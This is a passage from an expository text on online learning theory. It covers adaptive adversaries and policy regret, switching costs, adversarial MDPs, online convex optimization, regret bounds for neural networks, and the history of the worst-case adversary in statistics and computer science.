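The number of options therefore matters far more than it does under full information. With a billion experts, Hedge has a regret of at most 322 over 10,000 rounds. With bandit feedback and a billion options, the lower bound is $T/20$ until a billion rounds have passed, so no learner can guarantee an average regret below 0.05 before then. The number of experts matters less when $N$ experts recommend choices among the same $K$ options, because one observed loss is informative about every expert who gave that option some probability. Auer and colleagues' algorithm Exp4 has a regret of order $\sqrt{TK\ln N}$ in this setting.

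The learner incurs a loss on every exploratory choice. Exploration is tolerable in this theory because one bad choice adds at most 1 to the total loss and does not affect an oblivious adversary's later losses. Irreversible actions are different because they can affect later losses.

### Oblivious and adaptive adversaries

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) represents the loss in round $t$ as a function $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ of all the learner's decisions so far. This function depends only on the current decision $x_t$ if the adversary is oblivious, but may also depend on earlier decisions if the adversary is adaptive.

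Exp3's bound also holds against adaptive adversaries, but its meaning changes. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and neither incurs a loss in round 1. If the learner plays A first, both actions incur a loss of 1 in every later round, but if it plays B first, both incur a loss of 0.

| | Total loss over $T$ rounds |
| --- | --- |
| The learner starts with A | $T-1$ |
| Always A, judged on the losses that this learner faced | $T-1$ |
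| Always B, judged on the losses that this learner faced | $T-1$ |
| Always B, had the learner really played it | $0$ |

A learner that starts with A has zero ordinary regret, because always playing A or always playing B would have lost as much on the same rounds. But if it had played B from the start, its losses on those rounds would have been lower.

Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which counts how the environment would have reacted to the comparator. If $X_1,\dots,X_T$ are the learner's decisions, the two measures are

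$$\text{ordinary regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big] - \min_y\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big],$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big] - \min_y\,\sum_t f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

In ordinary regret, the comparator plays $y$ while the environment keeps reacting to the learner's actions, a situation that could never occur. Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal for oblivious adversaries. In the example, the learner's policy regret is $T-1$.

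A designer could even lower an algorithm's ordinary regret by making the comparators do worse. Arora and colleagues describe such an algorithm as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose that whenever the learner takes a certain action, the environment assigns a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. An algorithm that repeats that action forever has almost no regret, because every comparator also loses 1 in nearly every round.

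The two measures can also favor opposite behavior. Take a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the learner has these losses:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner cooperates | 0.3 | 1 |
| Learner defects | 0 | 0.7 |

The opponent plays tit for tat, so it cooperates in round 1 and afterwards copies the learner's previous move. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that always cooperates loses 3,000 and one that always defects loses about 7,000. Yet in every round, defecting loses 0.3 less than cooperating, whatever the opponent does in that round. Always defecting therefore has an ordinary regret of zero and a policy regret of about 4,000, while always cooperating has an ordinary regret of 3,000 and a policy regret of zero. Exp3's regret bound for two options and 10,000 rounds is about 167, so it cooperates in at most 555 rounds on average, and both players defect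 in most rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) studies whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and this game shows that in general it does not.

### No guarantee against unlimited memory

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. The proof generalizes the example with A and B. Every algorithm has some action that it takes first with probability at least $1/K$. If the learner starts with that action, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action from round 2 onward. Otherwise, all losses are 0. The learner's expected loss is then at least $(T-1)/K$, while any other fixed action would have lost nothing. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, policy regret is at least about 1,000. Randomizing the first action can reduce the risk but not remove it, and the learner has no data yet to guide that choice.

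Exp3 can also fail against an adversary that reacts in every round. The adversary runs its own copy of Exp3 on the learner's past decisions and sets each option's loss equal to the probability the copy gives it. Arora and colleagues report that Exp3's probabilities then converge to $1/K$ each, so it keeps losing about $1/K$ per round. If the learner had played a single option throughout, the copy would have reduced that option's probability after each loss, so the losses would have shrunk and their total would have been sublinear.

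Ordinary regret can have a natural interpretation when the adversary is adaptive, because some comparators have losses that do not depend on what the learner did before. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey both conclude that it has none, which is slightly too strong. Lee, Jung and Park (2025) give an example in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. They use a variant of Exp3 to decide when a language model should answer a question and when it should say it doesn't know. The options are confidence thresholds, and the feedback is a thumbs up or down on the answers the model gives. Users may react to earlier answers, so Lee and colleagues model the user as an adaptive adversary.

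They show that the number of wrong answers is at most a chosen fraction of all answers given, plus a term of order $\sqrt{T}$. One can derive this bound by comparing the learner with the highest threshold, at which the system never answers. The loss in their setup penalizes both abstentions and wrong answers, and at the highest threshold it is the same in every round, whatever the user does. Ordinary regret and policy regret therefore coincide for that comparator, and the bound holds even if users react. But a system that never answered would also satisfy it. To establish that the learner answers as often as it should, one has to compare it with lower thresholds, where the two kinds of regret can differ if users react.

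Lee and colleagues also improve the regret bound for bandit feedback. A rating on an answer reveals the loss of every threshold low enough to have let that answer through, and an abstention reveals the loss of every threshold that would also have abstained. For $H$ thresholds, the bound falls from order $\sqrt{TH\ln H}$ to $\sqrt{T\ln H}$, the same order as with full information.

### Environments with bounded memory

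Policy regret can be sublinear if the adversary has bounded memory. An adversary has memory $m$ if the loss in each round depends only on the learner's current decision and previous $m$ decisions. Oblivious adversaries have memory 0, and the tit-for-tat opponent has memory 1.

Arora and colleagues show that a simple change lets any no-regret bandit algorithm exploit this. The learner divides the game into batches of $\tau$ rounds and repeats one decision throughout each batch. At the end of the batch, it gives the algorithm the average loss, as if the batch had been one round. With batches of ten rounds against tit for tat, a batch of cooperation has an average loss of 0.37 if it follows a batch of defection and 0.30 otherwise. A batch of defection has an average loss of 0.63 after cooperation and 0.70 otherwise. Cooperation has the lower loss whatever the previous batch was, so an algorithm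 that minimizes ordinary regret over batches will learn to cooperate.

The method works because only the first $m$ rounds of a batch can depend on what the learner did in earlier batches. The remaining losses are the ones it would have incurred if it had played the same decision all along. If the original algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, and $\tau$ is greater than $m$, then

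$$\text{policy regret} \le \tau\,R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The term $\tau R(T/\tau)$ is the regret over batches, each counted as $\tau$ rounds. The term $Tm/\tau$ covers the $m$ affected rounds in each batch, and the final $\tau$ covers any leftover rounds. Longer batches reduce the effect of memory but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, the best batch length gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With ten options, a memory of 1 and 10,000 rounds, batches of ten give a bound of about 3,160, or 0.32 per round. With a million rounds and batches of 40, the bound is about 0.07 per round. The algorithm does not need $m$ as an input, but anyone relying on the bound has to be confident that $m$ is small, because the bound grows in proportion to $m$.

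Arora and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate. Later work settled this for switching costs, where the learner incurs an extra unit of loss whenever it changes its decision, which is a reaction with memory 1. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) constructs losses for two options such that the learner can find out which is better only by switching between them. If it switches about $T^{2/3}$ times, its switching costs total about that much. If it switches much less often, it cannot identify the better option and loses about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, which again adds up to $T^{2/3}$. That proof needed unbounded losses. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1.

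With full information, the best possible regret is still of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ when there are switching costs. Bandit feedback without switching costs also allows regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a fixed number of options. Combining bandit feedback with switching costs raises the rate to about $T^{2/3}$, because the learner then has to incur switching costs to get information about other options.

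Gan has since determined the best rate for switching costs up to a constant factor. When $T$ is large compared with $K$, it is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{(\ln(2 + T/K))^{2/3}},$$

which is slightly lower than plain batches can achieve. Gan's algorithm switches at random moments within a block and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch. In the hardest environments, the losses of all options drift up and down together, so two options are easiest to compare at moments close in time.

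### Decision processes with adversarial transitions

A Markov decision process models an environment's memory explicitly. The environment is in one of $S$ states, and the learner picks one of $A$ actions. The state and action determine the loss and the probabilities of the next state. In the episodic version, the process returns to its starting state after $H$ steps, so a bad action can leave the learner in a bad state only until the episode ends. The comparators are policies, or rules for choosing actions. Regret is calculated using the loss each policy would have incurred in the states it would have reached, so it accounts for how the state would have changed within an episode, much as policy regret does.

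Most research on adversarial Markov decision processes (MDPs) lets the losses change arbitrarily between episodes but keeps the transition probabilities fixed. If an adversary can also choose every transition, and the learner has only bandit feedback, regret must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study the cases in between, where an adversary controls the transitions at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode and the other transitions follow a stable but unknown random process. Their example is a communication network with one vulnerable router.

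If the adversarial steps are consecutive, their algorithm's regret over $E$ episodes is of order

$$H\sqrt{E\,(SA)^{\Lambda+1}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on the number of adversarial steps instead of the length of the episode. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a fully adversarial process puts a factor of $(SA)^H$, or about $10^{32}$, under the square root. With one adversarial step the factor is 1,600. Ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret then falls to 1 per episode, out of a maximum loss of 20, after about 640,000 episodes. Each further adversarial step multiplies the number of episodes needed by 40.

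Standard algorithms for these processes optimize a table of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. This fails when transitions are adversarial, because the same policy may visit a state often in one episode and never in the next. Schlisselberg and colleagues split the table according to what happened at the adversarial steps. Once those outcomes are fixed, the rest of the episode depends only on the stable transitions, so the learner can estimate it from past episodes. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of adversarial steps, and so does the regret bound.

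The improvement requires the adversary to be confined to a few steps, though its choices at those steps can be arbitrarily extreme. Earlier models of corrupted processes instead limited the total amount of interference, and their regret bounds grow linearly with the number of episodes if even one step is fully adversarial in every episode. Schlisselberg and colleagues' main algorithms need to know which steps are vulnerable. They also give an algorithm that does not, but its regret grows with $E^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{E}$.

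## Online convex optimization

Hedge and Exp3 choose from a finite list of options. Many decisions are instead about quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, and have infinitely many possible answers. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced an algorithm for such problems. His examples are factories and farms that must decide what to produce before they know what it will be worth. Researchers now usually call the subject online convex optimization.

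In each round, the learner picks a point $x_t$ from a convex set $\mathcal{K}$. The adversary then reveals a convex loss function $\ell_t$ on that set, and the learner incurs the loss $\ell_t(x_t)$. The comparators are all the points in $\mathcal{K}$.

### Convexity and gradients

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex and a ring is not. A factory's feasible production plans form a convex set if any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible.

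A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. For example, $x^2$ is convex and $\sin x$ is not. The gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ lists the slopes of $\ell$ at $x$, one for each coordinate. It points in the direction in which $\ell$ increases fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction.

A convex function never falls below its tangents. For any two points $x$ and $u$,

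$$\ell(u) \ge \ell(x) + \nabla\ell(x)\cdot(u-x),$$

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The gradient at one point therefore limits how much better any other point can be, however far away it is. At a corner, such as $|x|$ at 0, the gradient does not exist, but any line that touches the graph there from below can replace the tangent.

Prediction with expert advice is a special case in which the learner's point is its list of probabilities. Its expected loss is a linear function of them, and therefore convex. The convex formulation can also greatly reduce computation. If a route has 20 stages with a choice of two roads at each, there are about a million routes, and Hedge would need a weight for each route. A learner that works with the probability of using each road needs only 40 numbers.

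### Online gradient descent

Zinkevich's algorithm takes a step against the latest gradient, $g_t = \nabla\ell_t(x_t)$. If the step leaves the set, the algorithm moves to the closest point inside it, an operation called projection and written $\Pi_{\mathcal{K}}$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{K}}(x_t - \eta g_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls the size of the step. Let $D$ be the diameter of the set, which is the largest distance between any two of its points, and let $G$ be the length of the largest gradient that the adversary can produce. Then

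$$\mathrm{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

The proof, which follows Orabona, tracks the squared distance between the learner and an arbitrary comparator $u$ in $\mathcal{K}$.

1. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point in that set. The new point $x_{t+1}$ is therefore at least as close to $u$ as $x_t - \eta g_t$ was.
2. Expanding the square gives

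$$\|x_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|x_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t\cdot(x_t-u) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

3. Rearranging, and using the fact that no gradient is longer than $G$, gives

$$g_t\cdot(x_t-u) \le \frac{\|x_t-u\|^2 - \|x_{t+1}-u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

4. Because $\ell_t$ is convex, the tangent inequality gives

$$\ell_t(x_t)-\ell_t(u) \le g_t\cdot(x_t-u).$$

5. Adding up all the rounds cancels every distance except the first and the last. The first squared distance is at most $D^2$ and the last is at least 0, which leaves the bound above.

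Only Step 4 uses the convexity of the losses. Convexity ensures that whenever the learner does much worse than $u$ in a round, its next update brings it closer to $u$. Since the learner starts at most $D$ from $u$, this cannot happen too often.

The bound is smallest at $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, where it equals $DG\sqrt{T}$. For $D=2$, $G=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, the learning rate is 0.02 and the bound is 200, or 0.02 per round.

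One of Orabona's examples has these values of $D$ and $G$. The learner picks a number between $-1$ and $1$, and its loss is $z_t x_t$, where $z_1 = -0.5$ and the later values alternate between $1$ and $-1$. A learner that follows the leader jumps between the ends of the interval and loses 1 in every round after the first. Online gradient descent starting at 0 alternates between $0.01$ and $-0.01$, so it loses 0.01 per round. After 10,000 rounds its regret is about 100, compared with about 10,000 for following the leader.

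As with experts, coin flips show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If each $z_t$ is $1$ or $-1$ at random, the better end of the interval gains about 80 by luck over 10,000 rounds, so the lowest regret any learner can guarantee is between about 80 and 200.

A designer who does not know $T$ can use $\eta_t = D/(G\sqrt{t})$, which raises the bound to $1.5\,DG\sqrt{T}$. This guarantee requires a bounded set, and Orabona warns that the algorithm can fail on an unbounded one when its learning rate changes over time. He adds that the usual tuning of a learning rate on validation data makes no sense here, because the learner sees a single data stream and cannot replay it.

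### Gradient descent with less feedback

The update needs a gradient, which bandit feedback does not provide. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, showed how to estimate one from a single loss. In one dimension, the learner plays either $x+\delta$ or $x-\delta$ with equal probability. It divides the loss it observes by $\delta$ and gives the result a minus sign if it played the lower point. On average this equals

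$$\frac{\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x-\delta)}{2\delta},$$

which is the slope of the line between the two points on the graph. A small $\delta$ makes the estimate noisy, while a large one makes it less accurate on average and takes the learner further from the point it wanted to play. The best compromise gives an expected regret of order $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

Feedback can also arrive late. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026), losses arrive in batches, and an adversary can choose the batch lengths $b_1, b_2, \dots$ The learner can treat each batch as one long round, whose gradient may be up to $b_i G$ long. The same proof then gives a regret of at most

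$$DG\sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \cdots}.$$

With batches of one round each, the bound is the usual $DG\sqrt{T}$. With 100 batches of 100 rounds, the bound in the example above rises from 200 to 2,000. If all the feedback arrives in one batch at the end, the bound grows in proportion to $T$ and guarantees nothing. A matching lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible up to a constant factor for every fixed set of batch lengths.

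### Mirror descent

Online gradient descent has a weaker guarantee than Hedge when there are many experts. The set of probability vectors has diameter $D = \sqrt{2}$. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss does not change the regret, and it limits the norm of the gradient to $G = \sqrt{N}/2$. The bound $DG\sqrt{T}$ is then $\sqrt{NT/2}$, whereas the bound for Hedge is $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 2,236 for online gradient descent and 186 for Hedge.

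The difference comes from how the two algorithms measure distance. An equivalent way to write the gradient step is

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\min_{x\in\mathcal{K}}\Big\{ g_t\cdot x + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|x-x_t\|^2 \Big\}.$$

The first term favors points that would have done well in the last round, and the second penalizes moving far from the current point. Mirror descent keeps the first term and replaces half the squared distance in the second with a Bregman divergence. This is a measure of distance that the designer builds from a strictly convex function $R$, called the regularizer:

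$$B_R(x\,\|\,y) = R(x) - R(y) - \nabla R(y)\cdot(x-y).$$

The Bregman divergence is the gap at $x$ between $R$ and its tangent at $y$. If $R(x) = \frac12\|x\|^2$, the divergence is half the squared distance, so mirror descent is online gradient descent.

For probabilities, a natural choice is the negative entropy, $R(p) = \sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. Its Bregman divergence is $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$, which depends on the ratios between probabilities. The learner then minimizes

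$$\sum_i p_i\,\ell_{t,i} + \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{p_{t,i}}$$

over all probability vectors. At the minimum, $\ell_{t,i} + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln(p_i/p_{t,i})$ must be the same for every expert, since otherwise moving some probability from one expert to another would lower the total. Solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_{t+1,i} \propto p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{t,i}},$$

which is Hedge.

The regret proof also works with the divergence in place of the squared distance. If the learner starts with equal probabilities, the divergence from the starting point to any comparator is at most $\ln N$, which replaces $D^2/2$. The size of a gradient is now its largest coordinate in absolute value instead of its length. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss makes this size at most 1/2, so $\eta G^2T/2$ becomes $\eta T/8$. The sum, $\ln N/\eta + \eta T/8$, is the bound from the earlier proof for Hedge.

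A good regularizer curves strongly enough to keep each step small but varies little over the set, so that no comparator is far from the starting point. *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano, 2017) uses one to learn which users of a recommendation service belong together. Users can be grouped in too many ways to give each grouping a probability, so Christiano represents groupings by a matrix and uses the logarithm of its determinant, instead of entropy, as the regularizer.

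### Why the proof does not cover ordinary neural network training

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training usually changes the weights with a version of gradient descent, so the update resembles Zinkevich's. But common losses are generally not convex in the weights, even though they are convex in the network's output.

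Even a network with two weights can have a non-convex loss. Suppose it multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and should return 1 when given 1. Its squared error is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have a loss of 0, but the point halfway between them, $(0,0)$, has a loss of 1. A convex function could not be higher in the middle than at both ends.

Step 4 of the proof fails at $(0,0)$. The gradient there is zero, so the tangent inequality would imply that no weights have a loss below 1. Gradient descent that starts at $(0,0)$ never moves and has a loss of 1 in every round, although the best fixed weights have zero loss. In this small example, a random starting point would almost certainly avoid the problem. But the proof requires the inequality to hold in every round for its comparator, which is not guaranteed for a general network.

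More sophisticated algorithms do not easily get around this. Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* that no deterministic algorithm can achieve sublinear regret on nonconvex losses in general. A randomized learner could run Hedge on a fine grid of weights if the losses change gradually enough between neighboring points. But with 100 values for each of only ten weights, the grid would have $10^{20}$ points. Methods with sublinear regret therefore typically assume access to an oracle, a subroutine that solves a hard nonconvex problem on demand.

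Ordinary neural network training differs from online convex optimization in more than convexity. It goes through a fixed dataset, often more than once, and is usually judged by the final network's performance, whereas regret counts the losses along the way. Many training runs also use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that, as Orabona mentions, fails on particular sequences of losses. This doesn't mean that training works badly in practice, and there is a heuristic case that networks trained online behave as if they had a regret bound.

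### Regret bounds for neural networks

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2022) proves a regret bound for gradient descent on deep networks that are extremely wide, meaning that each layer has a very large number of units. Tiny changes to all the weights of such a network can add up to a large change in its output, so the weights hardly need to move from their random starting values. Within that small region, the output is almost a linear function of the weights. A convex loss applied to a linear function is convex, so the loss is almost convex in the weights.

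The losses are then nearly convex, which Chen and colleagues define as satisfying the tangent inequality up to an error of $\varepsilon$. Each round adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error in step 4, so the regret bound increases by $\varepsilon T$. They assume that

- every input has length 1;
- the loss is convex in the network's output and does not change too steeply;
- the starting weights are random, and the learner projects its weights back into a small ball around them after each step.

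The comparators are the networks whose weights lie in the same ball. With high probability over the random initialization, regret against the best of them is of order $\sqrt{T} + T/m^{1/6}$, where $m$ is the width and the other quantities are fixed. The second term comes from the remaining nonconvexity. An average regret of $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds and a width of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$, which is about $10^{12}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants.

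A small ball might contain only uninteresting networks, so Chen and colleagues also prove that some network in it can fit any labels on any $k$ inputs that are not too close together. This proof requires a width that grows as $k^{24}$, and the theorem that adds the regret bound requires one that grows as $k^{36}$. For $k=10$, the second width is already about $10^{36}$, before counting the factors for depth and input size, while layers in real networks typically have thousands or tens of thousands of units. The theorem shows that gradient descent on a deep network can have a regret bound against an adversary, but only for networks too wide to build.

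In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) study classification networks without requiring extreme width. Each unit outputs only the sign of a weighted sum. The adversary chooses the inputs, and a target network unknown to the learner determines the labels. Thresholds on an interval are networks with a single unit, so the halving strategy that defeats every learner of thresholds also works here. Daniely and colleagues rule it out by assuming that every input lies at least a margin $\gamma$ from any boundary where a first-layer unit changes its output.

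A first-layer margin makes the number of mistakes finite, but for some networks and input sequences every learner makes exponentially many mistakes in the input dimension. If every unit in every layer has a margin of $\gamma$, the number of mistakes is at most of order $\log Y/\gamma^{4L+2}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $Y$ is the number of possible labels and $L$ is the depth. For $L = 3$, $1/\gamma^{4L+2}$ is about 16,000 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and $10^{14}$ when $\gamma = 0.1$. If the adversary may also change some of the labels, a mistake bound of $M$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{MT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

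Their learner is not gradient descent. Earlier work by Rakhlin and co-authors used a minimax argument to obtain regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for networks with smoother units and limited weights, but the argument does not provide an explicit algorithm. These results suggest that adversarial data alone do not rule out low regret for neural networks. It is harder to prove that the training methods people use can achieve low regret for networks of realistic size.

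Barakat and colleagues keep plain gradient descent and instead restrict the losses to hidden-convex ones, which become convex after a smooth, one-to-one change of variables that the learner does not know. Suppose the loss is linear in weights $p_i$, but the learner adjusts $x_i$, where $p_i = x_i^2/4$. A gradient step multiplies $x_i$ by $1-\eta\ell_i/2$, and so multiplies $p_i$ by $(1-\eta\ell_i/2)^2$. For $\eta = 0.02$ and a loss of 1, this factor is 0.9801, compared with 0.9802 for Hedge. Gradient descent on $x$ is thus almost the same as multiplicative updates on $p$.

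Gradient descent provably has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on hidden-convex losses if its steps match those of mirror descent in the hidden variables for some regularizer and certain smoothness conditions hold. The previous bound was of order $T^{2/3}$. Without the match, regret grows in proportion to $T$ in at least one case, even though the losses are still hidden-convex.

Some formulations of neural network training have hidden convexity, but the two-weight network above does not. Its zero-loss weights satisfy $w_1w_2 = 1$ and form two separate curves. The minimizers of a convex function always form a connected set, and a smooth, one-to-one change of variables cannot join the two curves.

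### What the parameter vector represents

The decision $x_t$ in online convex optimization is a point that the update rule moves. It may be a production plan, a list of probabilities or the weights of a network. The proof for gradient descent is the same for all three because it uses only the point's distance from the comparator and the loss and gradient at that point.

The theorem for deep networks likewise evaluates the weights $\theta_t$ only through $\ell_t(f(\theta_t; x_t))$, where $x_t$ is now the input and $f(\theta_t; x_t)$ is the network's output. Weights can encode a procedure for choosing outputs, and that procedure may pursue an aim, but the theory has no term for the aim. In the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues, weights that make an agent look for doors and weights that make it look for red objects can have the same losses, and therefore the same regret, as long as every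 door is red.

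## Why the adversary was placed in the environment

The adversary in online learning comes from statistics and game theory. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald described inference as a game between a statistician and nature. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) traces the game-theoretic view of prediction to Wald. In his game, nature picks an unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin, and the statistician picks a rule for estimating it from data. Statisticians often have no grounds for considering some values more likely than others, so Wald proposed choosing the rule with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

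Suppose the statistician estimates a coin's bias from 100 flips and the loss is the squared error. The share of heads has an expected loss of at most 0.0025, reached when the coin is fair. Adding five imaginary heads and five imaginary tails to the count gives an expected loss of 0.0021 whatever the bias, and no rule has a lower worst-case expected loss. However, this rule does worse than the plain share on some coins. If the coin lands heads 10% of the time, the plain share has an expected loss of only 0.0009.

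Nature controls only the bias in this game. The flips are still independent draws, so the data still have a distribution.

### Repeated decisions without a distribution

Herbert Robbins weakened the remaining assumptions in the early 1950s by studying many decisions of the same kind together. For example, suppose a statistician has to guess whether each quantity in a long list is 1 or −1, given one measurement of each with standard normal noise. Wald's approach to a single measurement is to guess by its sign, which is wrong 16% of the time. But if 90% of the quantities are 1, guessing 1 unless the measurement is below −1.1 is wrong only 7% of the time. The statistician can estimate that proportion from the average of all the measurements. This works however the quantities came about, because the proportion is a fact about the list.

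James Hannan, a student of Robbins, recalls in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) that Robbins pointed out the problem is harder when decisions come one at a time and only the earlier data are available. Hannan's 1957 paper dealt with this difficulty for repeated games. His player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, but smooths the response so that small changes in the frequencies cannot flip it. Without the smoothing, the strategy is follow the leader. Chen (1997) explains in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game* that Hannan compared the player with the best simple strategy for someone who knows the opponent's frequencies, which is the best fixed action in hindsight.

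Hannan was an army meteorologist in the Second World War. He sometimes forecast the weather by searching the records for days with similar conditions and predicting whatever had usually followed. He agreed with his interviewers that this was something like playing against the past.

David Blackwell came to the same problem from pure game theory. The minimax theorem gives the payoff that a player can secure against any opponent in a zero-sum game, where the payoff is a single number. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) considered games in which each round yields several numbers. He asked whether a player who repeats such a game can force the average vector toward a given set, whatever the opponent does. Regret fits this framework if coordinate $i$ is the learner's loss minus the loss of option $i$. The learner has no regret if the average vector approaches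 the set in which no coordinate is positive. According to Hannan, Blackwell noticed this use of his theory only later. The opponent in a zero-sum game may be a real player with opposed interests, so Blackwell had a reason to consider the worst case other than ignorance about the data.

By the 1960s, "game against nature" had several meanings. Subert (1967), in *Repetitive Play of an Unknown Game Against Nature*, defined nature as a player who chooses "arbitrarily but with no regard whatsoever to the actions of the other player". In current terms, this is an oblivious adversary with no motive, because it ignores the payoffs and in effect fixes the whole sequence before play begins.

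Blackwell and Hannan assumed that the player knows the rules of the game and sees nature's moves. Subert's player knows only its own options and sees only its own loss. Subert was therefore studying arbitrary sequences with bandit feedback decades before Exp3. Before each round, the player tosses a biased coin to decide whether to test a random option or use the one with the lowest total loss in past tests. The tests become rarer but never stop. Subert proved that the player's average loss approaches that of the best fixed option, at a rate that holds for every sequence nature might choose.

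Thomas Cover, who sponsored Subert's report, had studied the prediction of arbitrary binary sequences. Averaged over all $2^T$ sequences of length $T$, every predictor is wrong half the time, because each prefix is followed by a 0 as often as by a 1. A predictor that does better than chance on some sequences must therefore do worse on others. Cover worked out exactly which trade-offs are possible. In one of them, the expected error rate exceeds the share of the rarer symbol by only about $0.4/\sqrt{T}$ on every sequence. For 10,000 bits, that is about 40 more mistakes than always guessing the more common symbol. The predictor can do well on lopsided sequences because it does slightly worse than chance on balanced ones.

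Data compression has a similar problem, which Wu and colleagues call the closest counterpart to online learning in information theory. A universal compressor should produce files nearly as short as the best code for the source, without knowing which source in a given class produced the data. With logarithmic loss, the worst-case excess length equals the minimax regret in fixed design. For $T$ independent bits of unknown bias, it grows as $\frac12\log_2 T$, or about 7 bits for a file of 10,000 bits.

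### The worst case in computer science

Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan brought a related idea to the analysis of algorithms in 1985. One problem they studied was which page a computer should remove from its fast memory to make room for another. An average-case analysis needs a probability distribution over the requests, and real programs rarely provide one. Sleator and Tarjan instead compared each rule with the best schedule chosen with knowledge of all future requests. For example, on every sequence of requests, removing the least recently used page from a 100-page memory causes at most about twice as many misses as the best schedule for a 50-page memory, apart from a small constant. Their approach became known as competitive analysis. Its comparator can change its decisions at every step, which makes it much stronger than a fixed one, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits a ratio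 of losses instead of a difference.

Littlestone and Warmuth wanted to help someone who has a pool of prediction algorithms and reason to think that one of them will do well, but who does not know which. The basic version of weighted majority predicts the answer with the most weight behind it and halves the weight of every algorithm that was wrong. Each mistake by the majority removes at least a quarter of the total weight. If the best of $N$ algorithms makes $m$ mistakes, its weight is still $2^{-m}$, so the number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

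$$2^{-m} \le N\left(\tfrac34\right)^M, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

With 1,000 algorithms, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the majority makes at most 48.

Researchers did much of this work without knowing that Hannan had already done it. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi identify strategies in papers from 1992 and 1993 as unrecognized versions of his, and suggest that others missed his results because he wrote cryptically. Wasserman (2011), in *Low Assumptions, High Dimensions*, wrote that most statisticians had never heard of the subject. He presents it as an extreme case of inference from weak assumptions: to a Bayesian everything is random, to a frequentist some things are, and to researchers who predict individual sequences "nothing is random". Apart from Blackwell, the researchers who developed the subject mainly wanted to drop assumptions about data.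 All of them, including Blackwell, ended up with an opponent who supplies the data, and the rediscoveries suggest that this setup follows from that aim.

### Two claims that begin with "for every"

A proof has to cover whatever the designer can neither choose nor know in advance. In online learning that means the losses. The designer does choose the algorithm, so the proof can name it and use its properties. The lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is therefore

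$$\inf_{A}\ \sup_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T}\ \mathrm{Regret}_T(A;\,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T),$$

where the designer picks the algorithm $A$ to make regret small, and the losses are then the worst ones for $A$.

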